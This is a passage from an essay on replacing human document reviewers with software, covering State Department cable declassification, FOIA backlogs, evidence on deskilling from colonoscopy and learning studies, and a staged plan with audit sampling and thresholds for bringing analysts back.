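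The department's results for 1998 show the same trade-off. The software cleared 72,891 of 121,536 cables for release, marked 1,427 to stay secret and left the other 47,218 to people. If 99.29% of the clearances were right, as in the earlier test, about 520 were wrong. At that error rate, leaving the clearances unread makes sense only if preventing a mistaken release is worth less than about 12 hours of work, and some secrets are surely worth more than that. Even so, reviewers read only a random subset of the cleared cables, according to Government Executive (2023). That policy is hard to defend if reviewers have time to read every cable carefully, but much easier if they would otherwise run out of time, especially since some of the 520 may be the earlier human reviewer's mistakes.

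This is a strong objection to requiring a person to confirm every decision, but a much weaker argument for having no expert at all. Even when there are more documents than analysts can review, the department still has analysts, and it uses their time for cables the software can't settle, quality checks and spotting new topics. Its 2024 slides describe the human role as permanent, although the software had cut the volume people had to review by 80%.

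The objection also depends on the size of the shortfall. The US Department of Homeland Security received more than a million requests for information in fiscal 2025 and ended the year with about 24,500 more pending than at the start, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. That shortfall is less than 2.5% of its intake, and the department might make it up with a few more staff or by automating the simplest requests. Unread requests stay in the queue, so the harm is delay. In the same article, Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warns that software trained on past responses would copy agencies' habit of redacting too much. A requester might be better off waiting for an expert's answer than getting a quick one with the important paragraph blacked out.

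An organisation's capacity to review documents is also partly its own choice. NHTSA's single screener had about 330 complaints a day because the agency had assigned one person to the job. Before automating because there are too many documents, an organisation should work out what enough experts would cost and say publicly why it won't pay for them.

An agency can openly decide that some documents don't need review. The US Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) announced in July that other agencies could declassify most information dated 2006 or earlier without referring it to the State Department, except for certain sensitive categories. Like automation, this removes expert reading, but people can see the rule and argue with it. If software quietly rejects the same documents, the public may believe that someone has reviewed them.

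### Losing the expertise

An organisation that removes its analysts may find them less able when it needs them back. The best-known evidence is still the Polish study in which experienced endoscopists, working without AI, found fewer growths after their clinics had introduced it than before. Sánchez reports that the drop remained after statistical adjustment, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a critical review, calls the finding contested. The review notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and that two related measures didn't fall significantly.

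A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after endoscopists stopped using AI. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, and afterwards was not significantly different from their starting rate.

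The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. Their trial also can't rule out a lasting loss, because the unadjusted confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

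Experiments on reading and reasoning also have conflicting results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with reading comprehension and then lost it solved 76% of the last three problems, against 89% for people who had never had it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed, while those who had solved more of the puzzles themselves improved more. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, though the researchers tried to adjust for that. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was removed, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. However, the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so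 they hardly test whether participants could do a new one.

All of these people kept working, whereas an analyst whose job has gone is more like a doctor returning from a career break. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. Longer breaks generally weaken skills more, but estimates of the loss vary widely, and most of the studies tested novices. None of this evidence measures how quickly people lose the ability to judge documents.

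It probably matters where the analyst's expertise comes from. The Aviation Safety Reporting System's analysts have at least ten years of experience in their field, much of it gained before they read any reports. They would still know how to fly if software took over the reading, though their knowledge of current aircraft would become dated. A lawyer who learned what matters in a case by reading its emails has no other source for that knowledge, and a successor who never reads them won't learn it.

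Organisations can reduce the risk by having the remaining experts review some documents each month without seeing the machine's output. The design of AI help may matter too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which unrestricted AI hurt school students' later unaided work in mathematics, while a tutor built to guide them through the problems avoided most of the harm. An occasional day without the machine would show whether the experts can still do the work and how many would be needed to return to fully manual review.

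### Withdrawing in stages

An organisation that meets these conditions can withdraw its analysts gradually. It should write down the test for each step beforehand, because people who have already spent the savings will be reluctant to conclude that the system failed.

| Stage | What experts do | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Decide every document without seeing the machine's labels | The machine's misses stay below the agreed limit on each type of document | Does not apply |
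| Split queue | Read what the machine accepts or is unsure about, unfamiliar kinds of document, and a random sample of rejections | Several samples, of a size fixed in advance, stay within the limit | A sample exceeds the limit, or the experts' queue grows faster than they can read it |
| Sample audit | Read a random sample each month and rule on appeals | There is no later stage | A sample exceeds the limit, a serious miss comes to light, or the model, prompt or criteria change |

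The silent trial gives the best evidence for the least extra work, because analysts are already reading every report. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 1% are relevant. In a year its analysts would see about 1,200 relevant reports, and a machine with 95% recall would miss about 60 of them. These results would be enough to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least about 94%, not counting any relevant reports that both the machine and the analysts missed. Once analysts no longer read everything, they would have to check thousands of the machine's rejections to learn as much.

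The State Department instead tested its software on the 1997 cables that people had already judged. This is quicker, but it can't show how the software will handle next year's topics, so the department also has people read a new sample. The Pentagon is planning a similar trial for classifying its own documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an Air Force system will start in limited form within 180 days and become the authoritative reference for all original classification decisions if the pilot meets its goals. Going straight from a limited pilot to all such decisions would leave little chance to find the kinds of document the system handles badly.

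The test for bringing analysts back needs as much care as the test for removing them. Suppose the agency's experts read a sample of 500 rejected reports a month, which takes about 7 to 13 hours. Even when the machine is working normally, the sample has a 23% chance of containing at least one miss, so a rule that recalled the analysts after a single miss would cause a false alarm in nearly one month in four. Requiring two misses in the same month would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 3% a month.

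| What has happened to the machine | Chance of two or more misses in a month's sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing, recall is still 95% | 3% |
| Recall has fallen to 75% | 38% |
| It rejects every relevant report | 97% |

The audit would almost certainly catch a complete failure within a month, but it could easily take three months to detect a fall in recall to 75%. Rerunning the fixed test set described earlier would catch many such drops sooner. The experts should also return if even one missed document describes a lethal fault.

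Going back to human review means rereading old rejected reports as well as reading the next month's. If the problem began three months ago, some of about 28,000 rejected reports may have been wrongly rejected, and rereading them all would take 400 to 700 hours. The agency needs to have kept those reports and to know where it will find the extra readers. If it can't find enough, it can start with the document types in which the audit found misses.

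Auditing a sample takes analysts about a dozen hours a month, while reading all 10,000 reports would take 140 to 250. An expert still decides the right answer for some of the documents, so the review is not fully automated. Those answers are the agency's main evidence that the machine still works. Ending the audit would save only those dozen hours a month, and the next failure could then continue until an accident revealed it.

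Ending the audit would be reasonable where a miss does little harm, as in an office that sorts newsletters for its own staff, but not at an agency looking for the next faulty ignition switch. The audit takes roughly 120 hours a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the machine will fail completely that year and that nobody would notice without the audit. The failure would add about 1,140 misses, so the audit is worthwhile if avoiding one miss is worth more than about ten and a half hours of work.
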